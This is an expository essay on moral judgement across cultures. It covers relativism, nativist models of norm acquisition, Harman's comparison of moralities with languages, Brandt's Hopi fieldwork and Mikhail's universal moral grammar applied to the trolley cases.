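# Moral judgement across cultures: what is universal and what depends on context

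## What it means for a moral judgement to be fixed or to vary

Moral judgements are evaluations of acts, people and practices as right or wrong, good or bad, just or unjust. People in all known societies make them, and they agree about some matters and differ about others. For example, most societies have rules against killing and assault, but they differ greatly in whom those rules protect and what exceptions they allow. Part of this pattern may come from a shared cognitive architecture, the mental mechanisms that develop in any normal human mind, and part from circumstance, upbringing and institutions.

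According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), the Greek historian Herodotus and the sophist Protagoras both appeared to endorse some form of relativism. Relativism became prominent only in the twentieth century, when the anthropologist Franz Boas and his students, including Ruth Benedict and Margaret Mead, challenged the assumption that European values were superior. In 1947, while the United Nations debated universal human rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that moral values are relative to cultures and that no one can show one culture's values to be better than another's. Anthropologists had good evidence that customs differ, but the claim that nobody can rank them needs a separate argument.

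### Two kinds of relativism

Descriptive relativism is the empirical claim that societies disagree deeply and widely about morality, and that these disagreements matter much more than any agreements. Fieldwork and experiments bear on it directly. Metaethical relativism is the claim that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to a group or a moral framework. On this view, "polygamy is wrong" may be true relative to one society and false relative to another, and there is no fact about whether it is true in an absolute sense.

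Philosophers generally agree that descriptive relativism, even if entirely true, would not establish metaethical relativism. Some moral disagreements may be resolvable, because one side has made a factual or logical mistake, or because self-interest or prejudice has distorted its judgement. A relativist therefore has to show that many basic disagreements would persist among reasonable and well-informed people. Such persistent disagreement would also be compatible with moral scepticism, the view that nobody has moral knowledge, and with non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are not the kind of thing that can be true or false. So the relativist must also show that relative truth explains the disagreement better than these views do. Defenders of metaethical relativism, such as Gilbert Harman, argue for these two claims separately.

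Worldwide agreement would not refute metaethical relativism, since every group might hold the same code for reasons unconnected with its truth. It would, however, remove the main motive for being a relativist. Barrett (2026), in *Morality*, distinguishes a normative use of the word "morality", for what actually is good or bad, from a descriptive use, for what people consider good or bad. Cognitive scientists have mostly studied morality in the descriptive sense, so a finding that some judgement is universal is primarily a finding about what people consider good or bad.

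### Four levels of agreement

Two societies can agree at one level and disagree at another, so asking simply whether they agree is usually too coarse. Suppose a woman attends a neighbour's funeral in a bright red coat because she has come straight from work and would have missed the service if she had gone home to change.

- **Feature.** A feature is a property of an act to which moral judgement responds. Her coat may show disrespect to the bereaved, while her presence gives them support. Two communities agree at this level if people in both treat disrespect and support as morally relevant. Members of another community might respond to something else entirely, such as whether the colour pollutes the ritual.
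- **Weight.** Weight is how much a feature counts when it conflicts with others. People may all care about both respect and support, yet differ over which matters more when she can't offer both.
- **Scope.** Scope is the set of people, places and times to which a rule applies. The rule about dress might bind the dead man's kin but not his neighbours, or it might bind everyone who enters the building. Some norms apply to everyone, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* notes, and others apply only to members of one gender or to people in positions of leadership.
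- **Verdict.** The verdict is the final judgement on the act: she did wrong, or she did not.

Verdicts can differ even when everything else is the same. If red is a colour of mourning in one of the two communities, the woman's coat shows respect there. Barrett uses dress at weddings and funerals to raise the possibility that varied customs may rest on a shared principle such as "don't be rude". Communities can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. One might excuse the woman because her support outweighs the slight, and another because its dress rule never covered neighbours. A survey that recorded only verdicts would show disagreement in the first case and agreement in the second, and both results would be misleading.

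Virtually all human groups have some norm about harm, so harm looks like a shared feature, but groups can still reach opposite verdicts on a fight. *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (Sripada and Stich, 2012) compares the Semai of the Malaysian rain forest, who forbid hitting, fighting, insults and slander, with the Yanomamö of South America, who permit violence to settle conflicts and prize displays of fighting bravado. Harm norms also vary in scope, since many groups distinguish sharply between harming a member of the community and harming an outsider, while many others do not.

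### Why architecture and circumstance are not rivals

It is tempting to credit universal judgements to human nature and variable ones to culture. Neither inference is safe.

A shared mechanism can produce different results when it receives different inputs. Sripada and Stich propose that all humans have an innate mechanism for acquiring norms, which detects cues that a rule prevails locally and infers its content. In their account, a second mechanism stores the rule and motivates people to follow it for its own sake and to punish those who break it. A Semai child and a Yanomamö child would have the same mechanisms, working normally, but would grow up with very different rules about fighting.

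Universality does not show that a judgement is innate. All known cultures control fire, as Dale (2022) acknowledges in *The evolution of moral belief*, but this is no reason to posit an evolved mechanism for using it. People everywhere had the same needs and found the same solution. Moral rules could arise in this way too. The philosopher David Copp argues that all societies have the same basic needs, including the need to maintain their population and their system of cooperation across generations, so the codes they have reason to select will tend to be similar. Copp is concerned with which codes are justified, but a similar argument can be made about what causes codes to be alike. Societies without rules that served these needs would tend to dissolve, and those that survived would have similar rules.

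| Main source | The judgement is nearly universal | The judgement varies |
|---|---|---|
| Shared architecture | An innate aversion favours similar rules everywhere, as may happen with incest inside the nuclear family | One learning mechanism takes in different local rules, as with norms about fighting |
| Circumstance and institutions | Every society faces the same problem and reaches a similar rule, as with keeping up cooperation | Societies face different problems or hold different beliefs, as when concern for royal bloodlines favours marriage between cousins |

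Parts of a single norm can differ in how widely they are shared and in what explains them. An innate aversion might explain why nearly every society forbids sex between siblings, while local history explains how far the ban extends to cousins.

### Three models of innate structure

Sripada (2008), in *Nativism and moral psychology*, sets out three models of how the mind might shape the content of moral norms, each of which would produce a different pattern of norms across societies. A baseline for comparison is what Sripada and Stich call the Pac-Man thesis, that children acquire all and only the norms present around them. If the thesis were true, any regularity across cultures would have to come from outside the acquisition system, from shared problems, contact between societies or common descent.

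**Innate rules.** On this model, some norms are innate. Sripada and Stich count a rule as innate if it would emerge in a child's mind across a wide range of environments, even if nobody the child learns from holds it. If such rules existed, they should appear in every human group, barring extraordinary circumstances. The prohibition of incest is probably the best candidate, but it has exceptions. Brother-sister marriage occurred with some frequency in Roman Egypt, and royal lineages in Egypt, Hawaii and the Inca empire practised it. Sripada and Stich tentatively conclude that the evidence does not support innate norms.

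The principles-and-parameters model comes from Noam Chomsky's account of language, in which fixed principles contain a few open settings that a child's experience determines. A moral version might have a fixed principle against harming protected people without justification, and an open setting for who counts as protected. Moralities would then vary only within limits. Three settings with two positions each, for instance, would allow only eight moralities. Societies would be expected to cluster into a limited number of types, and there would be some conceivable rules that no child could acquire. The hypothesis of a universal moral grammar, which holds that humans share unconscious principles for analysing acts, is a model of this kind. Rex and Abrantes (2016), in *Moral Nativism*, found little evidence that moral judgements follow the model. They did think that the ease with which people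 learn moral rules suggests a brain somehow prepared to learn them.

**Innate biases.** On this view, the mind has innate structure that is "predisposed to favor the emergence or propagation" of some norms (Sripada, quoted by Dale), or to disfavour their competitors, rather than innate rules or a fixed menu of them. Sripada and Stich describe how such a bias could work as children imperfectly copy their elders' norms. Some rules are easier to notice, infer or remember, or fit better with people's emotions, so copying errors that lead towards those rules tend to persist, while errors in the other direction tend to disappear. The effect on any one child may be slight but can accumulate over generations. Suppose that in each generation only 2 per cent of those who would have learned rule A acquire the more attractive rule B instead, and nobody moves the other way. After 50 generations, the share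 holding rule A would be 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent, of what it was originally.

The biases model predicts recurring themes, wide variation in the specific rules under each theme, and occasional exceptions, which is close to what Sripada and Stich find in the ethnographic record. Almost all recorded societies, for example, prohibit some form of incest, but the Bedouins of the Arabian Peninsula encourage marriage between first cousins, while other groups treat marriage with anyone in the tribal unit as incestuous. Dale argues that this variation is evidence against innate content and fits an innate bias well. He also cites the Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children who grew up together very rarely married each other, although nobody had told them that relationships within the group were off limits. The usual explanation is that the mind treats childhood companions as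 kin.

This account does not explain how a supposed instinctive aversion to sex with people one grew up with became a taboo against sex with siblings. *Are moral norms rooted in instincts?* (Cofnas 2020) discusses this objection, which comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. The biases model also risks fitting too much, because almost any uneven distribution of norms is compatible with some bias. The model is therefore informative only where there is independent evidence of the bias, which the kibbutz studies aim to provide. Dale concedes that a cultural explanation might be better if a significant number of incest norms targeted people who were not genetic relatives.

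### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Researchers need to sample a wide range of societies, because a few similar ones cannot show that a moral judgement is universal. An innate rule should appear among both foragers and city dwellers, while a rule that solves a local problem should appear only where that problem exists. Barrett warns of persistent biases in which communities researchers study and in who does the research, and considers it an open question whether any moral universals exist. Societies may also have borrowed rules from one another, and two communities that got a rule from the same source are not independent observations. People within a culture also disagree, and averaging their judgements hides this.

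Even a perfect sample of societies could not distinguish an innate rule from a solution to a problem that every society faces, because there would be no society without the problem to compare. Early development can provide other evidence. If children show a response without instruction, or before they have had much chance to learn it, the mind's innate structure is the more likely source. Sripada and Stich point out that adults teach children which acts are wrong but seldom teach them to be angry at wrongdoers, and children become angry anyway. The content of norms seems to depend more on learning. They report a study of 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders or small farmers, in which much of the adult variation in norms of cooperation and fairness was already present by age nine. A comparison of Hyde Park in Illinois with Bhubaneswar in India found most differences in place by age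 seven. Children of that age have had years of exposure to local rules, so these results show how early the learning happens, but they don't rule out that children find some norms easier to learn than others.

Researchers also need tests that hold beliefs about the facts constant. People who agree that one should promote human welfare may still disagree about an act because they expect different consequences from it or hold different beliefs about the soul. An experimenter can try to remove such differences by stipulating the facts in a story. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt did this with a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception and feel closer afterwards. Participants continued to call the act wrong even when they could give no reason. Their verdict may never have depended on harm, or some of them may not have believed that the act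 was harmless. Researchers could distinguish these explanations only by also asking participants what they believed.

Ordinary moral words are poor measures for comparing judgements across cultures. People almost anywhere would agree that "murder is wrong", but "murder" roughly means killing that is not permissible, so their agreement doesn't show which killings they condemn. Sripada and Stich recommend describing acts in non-moral terms wherever possible. Warriors and pacifists may likewise both value "courage" while applying the word to very different conduct. The philosopher Donald Davidson had the opposite worry, that mistranslation can create apparent disagreement. He argued that if foreigners seem to hold bizarre beliefs about trees, it is more likely that someone has mistranslated their word for "tree", and he thought the same held for moral concepts. Questionnaires need measurement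 invariance, which means that they measure the same thing in the same way in every group compared. If people in one country read "respect for authority" as obeying their parents and people in another read it as obeying the police, equal scores would not indicate equal values.

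## Harman's comparison of moralities with languages

The American philosopher Gilbert Harman defended moral relativism from the 1970s onwards, but he changed his mind about what kind of doctrine it is. He later compared moralities with languages. People speak many languages, and it makes no sense to ask which one is true. Yet each language has grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, so its speakers can make mistakes. Languages also seem to share a good deal of structure. If moralities resemble languages in these ways, relativism does not require societies to disagree about everything, and discovering a moral universal would not refute it.

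### From the meaning of "wrong" to the existence of moralities

In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, Harman (1978) distinguished three doctrines, all of which he was then inclined to accept. The first, metaethical relativism, holds that conflicting judgements about the same act can both be fully correct. The second, which he called moral judgement relativism, holds that "lying is wrong" is incomplete and means that lying is wrong in relation to some set of moral demands, just as "George is tall" means that he is tall in comparison with some group, such as men or basketball players. The third, a relativism about agents, holds that two people can be subject to different moral demands without any deeper demand that explains the difference.

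The claim about meaning has difficulty explaining moral disagreement. The philosopher Richard Brandt once proposed that "it would be wrong to do X" means that the speaker would feel obliged not to do X if she were normal, impartial and fully informed. Suppose one woman says abortion is wrong and another says it is not. On Brandt's analysis, each is talking about her own hypothetical feelings, so both could be right and they do not really disagree. Harman reports Charles Stevenson's objection that an analysis with this result turns genuine disputes into pseudo-issues.

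By 2015, when he published *Moral relativism is moral realism*, Harman had stopped stating relativism as a claim about the logical form of moral sentences. He now classed it as a version of moral realism, the view that there are moral facts. He argued that moralities are real in a similar way to languages. He also compared morality with motion. In his note *Relativism Truth and Testing*, Jill looks down from Saturn and says that Harman is moving. He is at rest relative to the Earth, but her remark is not false, because she is judging from another frame of reference.

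Neither comparison depends on what speakers have in mind. A person may believe that the grammar of her own dialect is universal and that speakers of other dialects make mistakes. Most of her grammatical claims are still true of her own dialect, even though she is wrong about the others. In a passage quoted by one of his critics in *What Is Harman-Style Relativism?*, Harman says that ordinary moral judgements could be true in the same way, relative to the speaker's framework, even if the speaker takes them to be true everywhere.

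Ordinary speakers may be less consistent than Stevenson's objection assumes. Experimenters have described two people who disagree about a moral claim and asked participants whether only one of them could be right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, participants are more likely to say yes when the two people share a culture than when they come from very different cultures, and more likely to say yes about robbery than about abortion. People who tacitly judged by a shared framework might well answer this way. But the answers are evidence about what people think moral truth is like, and people could be mistaken about that.

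The comparison with languages fails in one important respect, because moralities can give incompatible instructions about the same act. French grammar does not forbid anything that a Japanese speaker does in Japanese, and one person can speak both languages. Velleman (2015), in *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, gives the example of female circumcision, which the Kikuyu accept and the Mbuti consider wrong. On a relativist view both may be speaking the truth, since one group is talking about what is wrong for the Kikuyu and the other about what is wrong for the Mbuti. They still disagree over how to treat young women. If a girl had a Kikuyu father and a Mbuti mother, her parents would still have to decide whether she should be circumcised, even if both spoke truly.

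### I-morality and the child's settings

Chomsky distinguishes a public language such as English from an I-language, the system in one speaker's mind that determines which sentences she can form and understand. In "Moral Relativism Explained" (2012), Harman used the term I-morality for the moral counterpart, the system in one person's mind with which she judges acts. The concept helps with an old difficulty for relativism. If moral truth is relative to a group, relativists have to say which group, and each person belongs to a nation, a religion, an ethnic group and other groups at once. Linguists have a similar problem in drawing the boundary between a language and a dialect, which they can avoid by treating individual grammars as basic and "English" as a loose name for many similar ones.

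This solution weakens something many relativists value about their position, which is that it makes morality more than a matter of individual opinion. If the standard is each person's I-morality, a dissident is not wrong merely because her neighbours disagree with her, but her neighbours need not be concerned if they are wrong by her standard.

Harman suggested that a child may acquire an I-morality by setting a few parameters, as in the principles-and-parameters model of grammar. If one parameter determined whom a rule against harm protects, adults in two societies with different settings would both respond to harm, but their rules would differ in whom they protect. The principles John Mikhail has proposed for a universal moral grammar are candidates for the part that does not vary.

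In the 2015 paper Harman was most interested in aspects of morality that seem to depend on recursive structure and that other animals lack. A recursive rule can apply to its own results, as when one clause contains another. The judgement that it is wrong to encourage someone to break a promise has this form, because it judges one act by reference to another act that can itself be judged. Harman also speculated that bargaining influences the content of moral and legal systems. Bargained rules could end up anywhere that the balance of power between the parties allowed, whereas moralities that differed in a parameter would differ in discrete steps, because a child can choose only among the settings that the mind makes available.

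None of this excludes moral universals, and Harman's 1978 definition of relativism about agents already allowed for them. The definition requires only that a moral demand can apply to one person and not to another, although other moral demands do apply to the second person. The difference must not result from a further demand that applies to both people in their different circumstances.

This last condition sets aside differences that every universalist accepts. Jack ought to drive on the left in England and Mary on the right in France, but both are subject to the same demand to drive on the side that law and custom designate. A and B could satisfy the definition even if they disagreed only about D.

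Harman considered the objection that some principle must explain why D applies to A and not to B, and that this principle looks like the deeper demand that the definition rules out. The comparison with languages suggests a reply. A woman puts her verbs at the end of the sentence because she grew up in Osaka, but no rule of Japanese grammar mentions Osaka. Similarly, a person's upbringing might explain why a demand applies to her without being a further demand on anyone.

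### The earlier account of implicit agreements

In "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975), Harman had based relativism on agreements. He concentrated on what he called inner judgements, such as the judgement that someone ought to keep a promise. These imply that the person has reasons capable of motivating her. In Harman's view, being rational is not enough to give her such reasons, and she is likely to have them only if she has implicitly agreed with others about how to act. This kind of "ought" therefore applies only among the parties to an agreement, and a tyrant who shares no relevant agreement with his victims may have no reason to spare them. Harman accepted something close to this about Hitler, or a partly fictional version of him.

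In the 1975 paper, Harman also offered an explanation for the common judgement that harming someone is worse than failing to help them. Everyone gains from a rule against harm, but the rich and powerful would gain little from a strong rule of mutual aid and would have to do most of the helping. People of unequal power might therefore settle on a strict rule against harm and a weaker duty to help. If every society is unequal, this explanation predicts that the judgement will be nearly universal even without an innate principle behind it.

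Critics have asked why such agreements should bind anyone. The weak may have been prudent to accept the terms the strong offered, but this does not obviously give the terms moral authority. An agreement also binds people only if they ought to keep agreements, and Harman cannot derive that from a further agreement without starting a regress. His later account is more plausible as psychology, because in it children acquire a morality without agreeing to it and bargaining is only one influence on its content. But it does not solve the problem of authority, because having a certain I-morality does not by itself show that a woman ought to follow it.

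### What Wong, Prinz and Velleman take to be shared

David Wong gives human nature a larger role. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, Wong (2023) defines relativism as the view that there is no single true or most justified morality, and defends a moderate form on which there is a "bounded plurality" of such moralities. A morality must promote and regulate cooperation between people and bring some coherence to each person's motives, and facts about human beings limit which moralities can do this. The depth of self-interest is a central theme of Wong's *Natural Moralities*, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. No society can rely on pure altruism, so every adequate morality must include a norm of reciprocity, a fitting return of good for good. People also develop as agents within families and other close relationships, and a morality that demanded complete impartiality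 would undermine those relationships.

Wong thinks these limits still leave several adequate moralities. His main example is the contrast between traditions that give priority to relationships, such as Confucian and Ubuntu ethics, and traditions that give priority to personal autonomy and rights. In the film *A Great Wall*, a Chinese daughter learns the idea of privacy from a visiting American cousin and objects when her mother opens her letters. Her mother can't see why she should need permission to know what is going on in her daughter's life. Wong points out that the two sides in such conflicts can accept that each other's values are important but give them different weight.

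The argument depends on the claim that several moralities serve their purpose about equally well. This would be hard to verify, because adherents of different traditions may disagree about what a good life is, and so about which society is flourishing. A universalist can also ask why serving its purpose would make a morality true and not merely useful.

Jesse Prinz bases morality on emotion. He holds that an act is wrong if and only if an observer has a sentiment of disapproval towards it, so the same act can be wrong when one person judges it and right when another does. People share the capacity for these sentiments, but Prinz denies that morality is innate and allows that what arouses them can vary widely between cultures. Velleman thinks people share a drive to make sense to one another. Communities satisfy this drive by constructing different kinds of action, and people's reasons depend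 on the kinds available to them. In a community without the practice of dating, for instance, two people who eat together cannot be on a date, and nobody there can disagree with an outsider about whether dating before marriage is wrong. Velleman allows that all communities may address the same basic moral themes, but in incompatible ways.

### Can relativism become a map of what varies?

Harman's and Wong's positions suggest restating relativism as an account of where moralities can and can't differ.

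1. A morality is a system that people acquire and use, and there is more than one.
2. Human nature, the way children learn and the work that a morality does limit which systems can arise and last.
3. The limits leave several systems possible, and these differ in identifiable places, such as the weight of autonomy or the scope of a rule against harm.
4. No fact outside these systems makes one of them the single true morality.

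Fieldwork and experiments can support the first three statements, which together would be useful, but a universalist could accept all three. Societies have used different number systems, and human memory limits which ones people can use, but nobody concludes that the sum of seven and five is relative to a society. Without the fourth statement, the restatement makes no metaethical claim and is a more precise form of descriptive relativism.

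Even if every actual society accepted the same moral code, the metaethical dispute would remain open. Kagan observes in *Answering Moral Skepticism* that a relativist would still regard the code's principles as contingent, since societies could have accepted a different code. Anyone who thinks that basic moral truths must hold in all possible worlds would find this view unsatisfactory.

The fourth statement is also hard to formulate. *What Is Harman-Style Relativism?* considers a person whose moral framework includes the claim that killing animals for food is wrong. On a deflationary theory of truth, calling a claim true is just asserting it, so a person who accepts the claim about animals must also accept that it is true. That person can't then say that no moral framework is true. Harman needs a more substantial notion of truth, and the paper objects that he has not supplied one.

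Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, reconstructs and criticises Harman's argument for the fourth statement, which is an inference to the best explanation. People with fundamentally different moral outlooks often cannot resolve their disagreements by reasoning. A universalist has to suppose that many of them are badly placed to discover the moral truth. Harman finds it more plausible that both sides are right relative to their own frameworks. Dogramaci agrees that one should avoid attributing massive error, but argues that relativism is not the only way to do so. Perhaps each community has its own moral concepts. When an Aztec said that it was permissible to cut out a victim's heart, and an Egyptian denied it, they may have been using two different concepts of permission and both stating non-relative truths.

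Dogramaci prefers this proposal because of cases like Caligula's. If reasons depend on a person's own framework, a perfectly consistent Caligula has no reason to stop torturing people. Under the proposal, people today can use their own concept of a reason and truly say that he has one. But the proposal makes concepts contingent instead of truths, so someone may still ask whether her community has the right concepts. Dogramaci replies that this question has no deeper meaning, since "right" is itself one of the concepts the person asking already has, though a relativist may well give a similar answer.

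### From what people can believe to what is true

If psychologists discovered a moral belief that no normal human being could give up, this would not show that the belief was true. For centuries people found the axioms of Euclid's geometry impossible to doubt, but Wong notes that mathematicians now treat them as hypotheses about physical space that have alternatives. A belief may be universal because it is true and everyone can see that, or because human minds are built to hold it whether or not it is true.

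Some philosophers argue that an evolutionary explanation of our moral beliefs gives us reason to doubt them. Sharon Street points out that different evolutionary histories could have led to very different judgements, for instance that infanticide is laudable. If at most one of *n* rival sets of judgements is correct, and people have no special reason to trust their own, the chance that theirs is correct is at most 1 in *n*. Dogramaci calls this a moral lottery. He objects that it assumes creatures with those other histories would share human moral concepts, and so would contradict human judgements. If their concepts were different, their judgements would not be rivals to human ones, so there would be no lottery.

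Psychological limits can bear on moral truth if we add a further premise. If people can be obliged to do only what they are able to do, a morality that nobody could live by is not binding. If a morality is justified by how well it supports cooperation, as Wong holds, facts about human motives help determine which moralities are justified. And if the meaning of "wrong" depends partly on what people apply the word to, their shared dispositions help determine what counts as wrong. These premises belong to ethics or the philosophy of language, and psychologists can't establish them by finding more universals.

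### How much agreement relativism can absorb

Harman's weak definition is compatible with almost complete agreement, because it needs only two people and one demand. That makes it hard to refute, but a relativist who relied on it alone would say little about most actual disputes. Descriptive relativism is much easier to challenge, because it holds that disagreements matter more than agreements, so each well-supported moral universal counts against it.

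However, the number of shared principles is a poor measure of how much moralities still differ. Two societies could share the same hundred rules about killing, theft, promises and other matters, but one might apply them to everyone and the other only to free members of the tribe. That single difference in setting would allow people in the second society to own slaves. Chomsky likes to say that a Martian scientist would conclude that all humans speak one language with minor local variations, yet those variations are enough to prevent a Finn and a Korean from understanding each other. To be informative, a theory of morality would have to specify in advance which settings exist and which differences they can produce. If a relativist adds another setting whenever fieldworkers report a new custom, the theory is compatible with any finding.

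### Brandt and the Hopi children's birds

Universalists often reply that apparent moral disagreement is really disagreement about the facts. Brandt looked for a case that this could not explain. He did fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona and published the results as *Hopi Ethics* in 1954. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long. An informant told Brandt that nobody objected. Many Americans of the time would have called the practice cruel.

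Brandt looked for a difference in factual belief that could explain this, such as a Hopi belief that birds do not feel pain or that animals receive some compensation in an afterlife, but he did not find one. The Hopi he spoke to believed that animals could suffer, and if anything they regarded animals as more closely related to humans than his American readers did. He concluded that the difference was probably one of basic moral attitude.

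The conclusion is reasonable but uncertain. Brandt could rule out only the beliefs he had thought to ask about. He also did not show exactly how the two groups' moral views differed. The Hopi may have given an animal's pain no moral weight, given it less weight than children's play, or had a rule against cruelty that did not cover small birds. The Americans' disapproval of the children's game did not necessarily reflect a general principle about animal pain, since those who disapproved may have fished with hooks and eaten animals that farmers had treated roughly.

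*Why We Disagree on Matters of Conscience*, from the Center for Humans and Nature, describes a similar case from more recent fieldwork. Two people, one of them a whaler, disagree morally although both believe that gray whales are intelligent and sensitive, feel pain, and form meaningful relationships with one another and occasionally with humans. These shared beliefs are the ones most likely to matter to an opponent of whaling. As with the Hopi, the two may still differ over other facts, such as what whaling does for the community that depends on it.

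Harman's definition of metaethical relativism requires moral disagreements in which neither judgement rests on a failure to appreciate the facts fully, and appreciating a fact takes more than believing it. A person may know that a bird feels pain without ever having vividly imagined the pain. A universalist can say this of the Hopi children's parents, and a relativist can say the same of anyone who eats factory-farmed chicken. Settling the matter would require bringing both sides to the same vivid awareness and seeing whether they still disagreed, which Brandt's interviews could not do. The interviews are evidence for descriptive relativism about the treatment of animals, but they do not show whether either side was making a mistake.

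Brandt quotes some Hopi who were amazed at the suggestion that ethical questions might have no right answer. If they were typical, relativism was not part of what the Hopi meant by their moral judgements. That would support Harman's later decision not to present relativism as a theory of meaning.

### Does disagreement presuppose agreement?

Donald Davidson's argument about translation, if it succeeds, limits how far moral disagreement can go, regardless of what fieldwork finds. An interpreter who meets speakers of an unknown language has to work out what they mean and what they believe at the same time. She can do this only by assuming that they are mostly right, as she sees it, about the things around them. If her translation gave them strange beliefs about trees, Davidson would therefore conclude that the translation was wrong, and he took the same view of evaluations. If a people seemed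 to call every kind act wrong and every cruel one right, the interpreter would have better reason to swap her translations of "right" and "wrong" than to believe that their morality was inverted.

One reply is that "wrong" may be more like "amusing" than like "tree". We know that people laugh at very different things, so an interpreter who finds foreign jokes unfunny does not suspect that she has mistranslated the word for a joke. Davidson rejected this distinction and applied his argument to all evaluations. Relativists can also accept his argument but limit its conclusion to the most basic evaluations. Brandt's case is an example. Suppose that the Hopi applied a word to theft, assault and broken promises, and used it in anger and to blame people. An interpreter would have good reason to translate it as "wrong" even if they never applied it to the children's game with birds. Davidson's argument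 rules out complete moral disagreement, but it does not rule out a persistent disagreement about animals.

Charity in interpretation does not clearly favour the universalist. Davidson uses it to show that people mostly agree. On Dogramaci's reading, Harman relies on a similar principle when he interprets rival communities as both speaking truly, and so arrives at relativism. Dogramaci also starts from this principle but concludes that the communities are stating non-relative truths using different concepts. The principle requires an interpreter to avoid attributing too much error, but it leaves open whether she should do so by finding agreement, relativising truth or distinguishing concepts.

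Philippa Foot argued that moral concepts themselves limit what can count as a virtue or an obligation, just as the concept of rudeness limits what behaviour can count as rude. If someone said that a good person is one who clasps his hands three times an hour, and could not connect this with any human good or harm, listeners would not know what he meant by "good". Relativists reply that such limits are either loose or not shared. Warriors and pacifists can both value courage because the word is loose enough to cover very different acts. If it means only steadiness in battle, they can agree about which acts qualify, but pacifists don't value it.

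Foot later conceded part of the relativist's case. She still held that the concept of morality and the common features of human nature make some moral judgements objectively true, such as the judgement that the Nazi attempt to exterminate the Jews was wrong. But she no longer thought that these constraints could settle every dispute. In some cases, she suggested, a judgement may be true by one society's standards and false by another's, and neither true nor false in any absolute sense, as people might say of standards of beauty. This position is close to Wong's, although Foot came to it from universalism, and the two differ mainly over how many disputes the constraints can settle.

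## Mikhail's universal moral grammar

Harman suggested that all moralities might share some fixed principles, but he did not work out what they were. John Mikhail, a legal scholar at Georgetown University, has tried to write some of them down. He argues that people everywhere judge acts by unconscious rules, and that some of these rules closely resemble the law of battery and homicide. If he is right, people who disagree about a killing may still analyse it in the same way.

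### From Rawls's remark to a research programme

The idea comes from a short passage in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where the philosopher John Rawls compared describing our sense of justice with describing a native speaker's sense of grammar. A linguist looks for principles that tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones as the speaker does, and these principles go far beyond any rules the speaker could state. Rawls expected a correct account of our moral capacities to go beyond everyday moral rules in a similar way.

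Marc Hauser, Liane Young and Fiery Cushman illustrate the linguistic half of the comparison in an early version of their chapter *Reviving Rawls' Linguistic Analogy* (2006). English speakers can say "Frank is more foolish than Joe is" but not "Frank is more foolish than Joe's". Young children do not make this mistake, although nobody teaches them the rule and few adults can explain it. The psychologists call such knowledge operative, because it guides what people do, and contrast it with expressed knowledge, which people can put into words.

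Mikhail developed Rawls's comparison in a doctoral thesis in 2000 and summarised his theory in *Universal moral grammar* (2007). The philosopher Susan Dwyer had already defended a similar view of moral knowledge, and Hauser added experiments and asked which parts of the moral faculty other animals share. In *The Linguistic Analogy* (2010), Dwyer, Hauser and Bryce Huebner acknowledged that the hypothesis needs a detailed description of the computations behind adult judgements and an account of how children acquire them, and Mikhail has done the most to supply the description.

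All of them borrow Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a person knows, and performance, which is how she uses that knowledge and can be affected by tiredness, drink or distraction. Rawls's "considered judgements" are the moral equivalent of a careful speaker's opinion about a sentence. People make these judgements calmly, with no personal stake and no mistakes about the facts.

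### The argument for moral grammar

People can judge an unlimited number of acts, including ones that are new to them. They cannot have memorised a verdict for each one, so they must apply general principles to the parts of an act. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) describe these parts as placeholders, such as agent, intention, action, recipient and harm. Changing the order of the parts can change the judgement. Most people condemn a mother who hits her three-year-old son for no reason, but few condemn a three-year-old who does the same to his mother. People often cannot explain their judgements, so at least some of the principles must be unconscious.

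This argument supports the existence of general principles, but it does not show that they are innate or specific to morality. People can also tell whether an unlimited number of new jokes are funny, often without being able to say why, but few psychologists conclude from this that people have an innate grammar of jokes. Mikhail relies on a second argument for innateness, which compares what children know about morality with what they could have learned from the people around them. He has described the overall evidence as giving "at least modest support" to the hypothesis of an innate moral faculty.

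### How the model reaches a verdict

Mikhail's best-known application of his theory is to two imaginary cases. In the switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one man. In the footbridge case, she can save the five only by pushing a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people think she may pull the switch but may not push the man.

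The number of deaths is the same in both cases, so something else must explain the difference. Mikhail proposes that the listener unconsciously converts the story into a structured description of the act, and that moral rules apply to that description.

1. **Timing.** The listener identifies the acts and events in the story and puts them in order.
2. **Causes.** She breaks them down into causes and effects. "The bystander diverted the trolley" becomes "the bystander did something that caused the trolley to change tracks". The listener also fills in what the story omits, for example that a trolley that kills a man must first hit his body.
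3. **Harms and benefits.** She classifies death and injury as bad effects, and the prevention of a bad effect as good.
4. **Intentions.** Unless there is evidence to the contrary, she assumes that the bystander wants the good effect and not the bad one. Whatever the bystander has to bring about in order to achieve the good effect is a means, and any other result is a side effect.
5. **Deontic rules.** She applies rules about what is forbidden, permitted or required.

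The main rules prohibit battery and homicide. In *Any Animal Whatever* (2013), Mikhail takes the definition of harmful battery from American tort law. The basic case has three elements: a voluntary act, an intention to cause harmful or offensive contact, and a resulting harmful contact. A person who has done all this may still have a defence, such as the other person's consent, as when a patient agrees to surgery.

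The principle of double effect can justify an act that these rules would otherwise forbid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of a good result even when it would be impermissible to cause the same harm as a means to that result. In Mikhail's version, the forbidden act must not itself be intended, the good effects must outweigh the bad, and there must be no morally better alternative.

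| Step | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | She pulls the switch, the trolley leaves the main track, and it later hits the man | She pushes the man, the trolley hits him, and it stops |
| Causes | Diverting the trolley saves the five and also leads to the collision | The collision saves the five |
| Harms and benefits | One death is bad, and preventing five deaths is good | The same |
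| Intentions | Diverting the trolley is the means, and the collision is a side effect | Pushing the man and having the trolley hit him are the means, and his death is a side effect |
| Deontic rules | She foresees battery and homicide but intends neither | She intends battery and foresees homicide |
| Verdict | Permissible | Forbidden |

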